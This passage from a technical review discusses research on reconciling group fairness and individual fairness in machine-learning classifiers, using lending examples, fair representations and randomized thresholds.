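Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, start from a finished set of predictions and look for the smallest change that achieves parity. They define parity as every group having the same distribution of scores, which is stricter than equal approval rates. They measure the change by the average squared difference between old and new scores.

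The best correction matches people by rank within their groups. If the groups are equally large, the woman at the 70th percentile of women and the man at the 70th percentile of men both receive the average of their two scores. Higher-ranked people still receive higher scores than lower-ranked people, which partly answers the old objection that parity lets a firm pick unqualified members of a group.

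The correction fails the Lipschitz condition for every constant unless the original predictions already satisfied parity. The proof also assumes that the correction can be applied to any score from any group. If the groups' distributions differ, the correction must change some score differently in different groups. Two people with that score start at distance 0 but receive different corrected scores, which violates the condition because any constant times 0 is 0. A partial correction fails for the same reason.

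Under a looser condition, the two can coexist. Say that a rule is (ε, δ)-fair if people whose original scores are within ε of each other receive new scores within δ of each other. Let L be the largest change the correction makes to anyone's score. The best parity rule is (ε, δ)-fair whenever

L ≤ (δ − ε)/2.

Two people who start at most ε apart can each move by at most L, so they end at most ε + 2L apart. If that exceeds δ, the lender can make part of the correction. Moving everyone a share t of the way keeps the two within δ of each other as long as t is at most (δ − ε)/(2L).

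For example, suppose two groups are equally large, with one group's scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 and the other's from 0.2 to 1. The best correction raises the first group's scores by 0.1 and lowers the second's by 0.1, so people from different groups who started with the same score end up 0.2 apart. If a regulator requires that people whose original scores are within 0.05 of each other have corrected scores within 0.15, the lender can make half the correction, which reduces the gap in average scores from 0.2 to 0.1.

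Xu and Strohmer applied the guarantee to predictions of grades for 20,454 law students and crime rates for 1,994 American communities. With a linear model of the students' grades, they estimated L at 0.96, although the root-mean-square change to a prediction was only 0.27. To guarantee (ε, δ)-fairness for the full correction, δ would have to exceed ε by about 1.9. If δ exceeds ε by a third of that, the guarantee covers the first third of the correction. The corrected predictions for actual pairs of students may be much closer than the theorem guarantees.

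*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* overstates this work by summarising it as proof that the two kinds of fairness cannot hold together "except in trivial cases". The impossibility covers only the smallest correction that achieves parity and partial versions of that correction, and the review omits the positive result for (ε, δ)-fairness. If parity means equal approval rates, a non-constant rule can satisfy both parity and the Lipschitz condition, as the chances of 20%, 0% and 5% in the running example show. That rule is unattractive because it favours applicants at 0.3 over those at 0.7, but it depends only on the score, with no adjustment for group.

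Xu and Strohmer do not cover equal opportunity, and their impossibility result does not apply to it directly. The most profitable rule under equal opportunity sometimes treats people with equal scores alike, as the cut-off of 0.8 does in the running example. The rule violates individual fairness at distance 0 only if people with the same score have different chances in different groups, which usually happens when each group needs its own threshold. Their positive result does apply, because its proof never uses parity. If a correction changes each person's chance by at most L, two people whose chances start within ε of each other end up within ε + 2L, whether the correction equalises approval rates or true positive rates.

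### Representations that bring groups together

A lender can also change the data before it trains a classifier. A program can replace each person's features with a new list of numbers, called a learned representation, that makes the groups look alike while keeping most other information.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, train two programs against each other. An encoder produces the new features, and a critic estimates the earthmover distance between the groups in the new space. The encoder tries to minimise

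information lost + α × earthmover distance,

where the information lost is the error in reconstructing the original features, and α sets the balance between the two aims. By the theorem on bias, if a classifier's scores change by at most K per unit of distance in the new space, the gap between the groups' average scores is at most K times the earthmover distance.

The same argument would give equal opportunity if the encoder brought together only the people who would repay. But Feng and colleagues bring whole groups together and do not measure true positive rates. Two groups can match as a whole while their qualified members remain far apart, as in the example of the employer and the finance students.

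A representation can also conceal how much the people it groups together differ. In the running example, an encoder could move S's applicants at 0.3 and T's at 0.7 to the same point. The good borrowers in S and T would then match exactly, so every rule based on the new features would satisfy equal opportunity. Of the 300 applicants at the shared point, 126 would repay, so a model trained on the new features would give each of them a score of 0.42. That score is accurate for the 300 together, but the repayment rate is 30% for those from S and 70% for those from T. Lending to all 300 would lose money, so the lender would prefer to refuse them all, including the 90 from T on whom it could have made a profit.

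If the encoder can see the protected attribute, it can also separate people who were alike. It might bring two groups together by raising everyone in one and lowering everyone in the other, as Hardt and colleagues' correction does when wealth is the only feature that matters. Equally wealthy people from different groups would then be far apart in the learned space, and a classifier could treat them very differently without violating the Lipschitz condition there. A claim that a system is individually fair therefore means little unless we know whether the distances are measured on the original or the learned features.

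Feng and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, including German credit records and more than 200,000 borrowers from a Chinese lending platform. They measured individual fairness by consistency, which is 1 minus the average difference between a person's score and that of the most similar other person. With gender as the protected attribute, they report that their method had the best parity and consistency of those they compared. But on the lending platform's data, deleting gender gave scores as fair as theirs. On a dataset of American incomes, a standard model rated men 2.39 times as likely as women to have a high income, and deleting the gender column only reduced this ratio to 1.95.

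Hiding race on the income data reduced accuracy more. The F1 score, which measures accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.64 to 0.42. The highest average score of any racial group fell from 1.70 times the lowest to 1.01 times. A model that gives everyone the same score has perfect parity and perfect consistency, so improvements on these two measures need to be read alongside the loss of accuracy.

In another test, the researchers selected 1,399 women who had high incomes and closely resembled men with high incomes, and relabelled the women as having low incomes. A classifier trained on the learned features still predicted high incomes for 84.4% of these women, compared with 40.6% for one trained on the original features. This suggests that the method can correct some deliberate mislabelling. But any method that raises women's scores in general would predict high incomes for more of these women,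 so the result does not prove that this method identified the mislabelled ones.

### Both criteria measured on the same system

Much of the practical work adds two penalties to the usual training goal, one for gaps between groups and one for treating similar people differently, and the developer sets the weight of each. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* lists 16 works that address both kinds of fairness, most commonly through such penalties, which are known as regularisation. The review finds little guidance on how to choose the weights.

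Suppose the individually fair lender in the running example pays a fine for each percentage point of difference in true positive rates. Each point earns it 255, so it keeps the full 20-point gap if the fine is below 255 and removes the gap entirely if the fine is above 255. No fine makes it prefer a gap of, say, five points to both extremes. A strict limit on the gap gives a regulator more control, at least in a population this simple.

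The evidence also comes from a narrow set of problems. Three standard datasets, on American incomes, COMPAS and German credit, are each used in about half of the 16 works. Few of the works study image or language systems. Developers have published code for only 56% of the methods, which makes the reported results harder to check. The review classifies the methods and the computation they require, but does not compare the sizes of the trade-offs.

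Zuo and Khalili report both criteria for the same classifiers, in their setting where applicants can improve their features. They compare the best fixed threshold with random thresholds on two datasets. One has 5,000 records generated from the credit score distributions of Black and white Americans. The other is used to predict which of 18,692 law students pass the bar exam.

To measure individual fairness, they divide the difference between two people's chances by the distance between those people, then take the largest ratio over all pairs. This ratio is the smallest constant for which the Lipschitz condition holds, so a lower value means greater individual fairness. The cap in the table limits how concentrated the random thresholds may be, and a lower cap spreads them more widely.

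| Data | Thresholds | Largest ratio of chances to distance | Gap in true positive rates | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | Fixed | 4.42 | 1.6 points | 0.986 |
| Credit scores | Random, cap 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.6 points | 0.975 |
| Law students | Fixed | 3.16 | 35.0 points | 0.680 |
| Law students | Random, cap 1 | 0.56 | 43.3 points | 0.587 |
| Law students | Random, cap 0.3 | 0.18 | 30.9 points | 0.545 |

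On the credit data, individual fairness improved more than fortyfold with almost no loss of accuracy, and the gap in true positive rates changed by no more than the normal variation between runs. Equal opportunity is easy to satisfy here because the predictions are nearly perfect, and a perfect predictor always satisfies it.

The law school data are harder to predict. On these data, random thresholds first widened the gap in true positive rates by about eight points, then narrowed it to slightly below its starting level as they became more spread out. One likely reason for the narrowing is that widely spread thresholds bring everyone's chances closer together. The F1 score fell by about a fifth. Zuo and Khalili conclude that the two kinds of fairness have no direct relationship in these tests, so making a classifier individually fairer need not make it less fair to groups. The results also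 show that greater individual fairness need not improve group fairness.

A further test used separate random thresholds for each racial group and required approximate statistical parity. On the credit data, reducing the gap in approval rates from 11.4 to 5.0 points lowered the F1 score from 0.818 to 0.756. Fixed thresholds with a gap of 11.5 points scored 0.857, so using random thresholds to smooth the decisions lowered the F1 score by about 0.04 at nearly the same level of parity.

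The individual fairness figures from this last test should be read cautiously because the distance between applicants includes race. A Black and a white applicant with equal credit scores therefore count as different, and the rule may give them different chances. Small and colleagues' continuous curves have a similar limitation because they smooth decisions only within each group. With a small change, Zuo and Khalili's linear program could enforce equal opportunity instead of parity, but they tested only parity.
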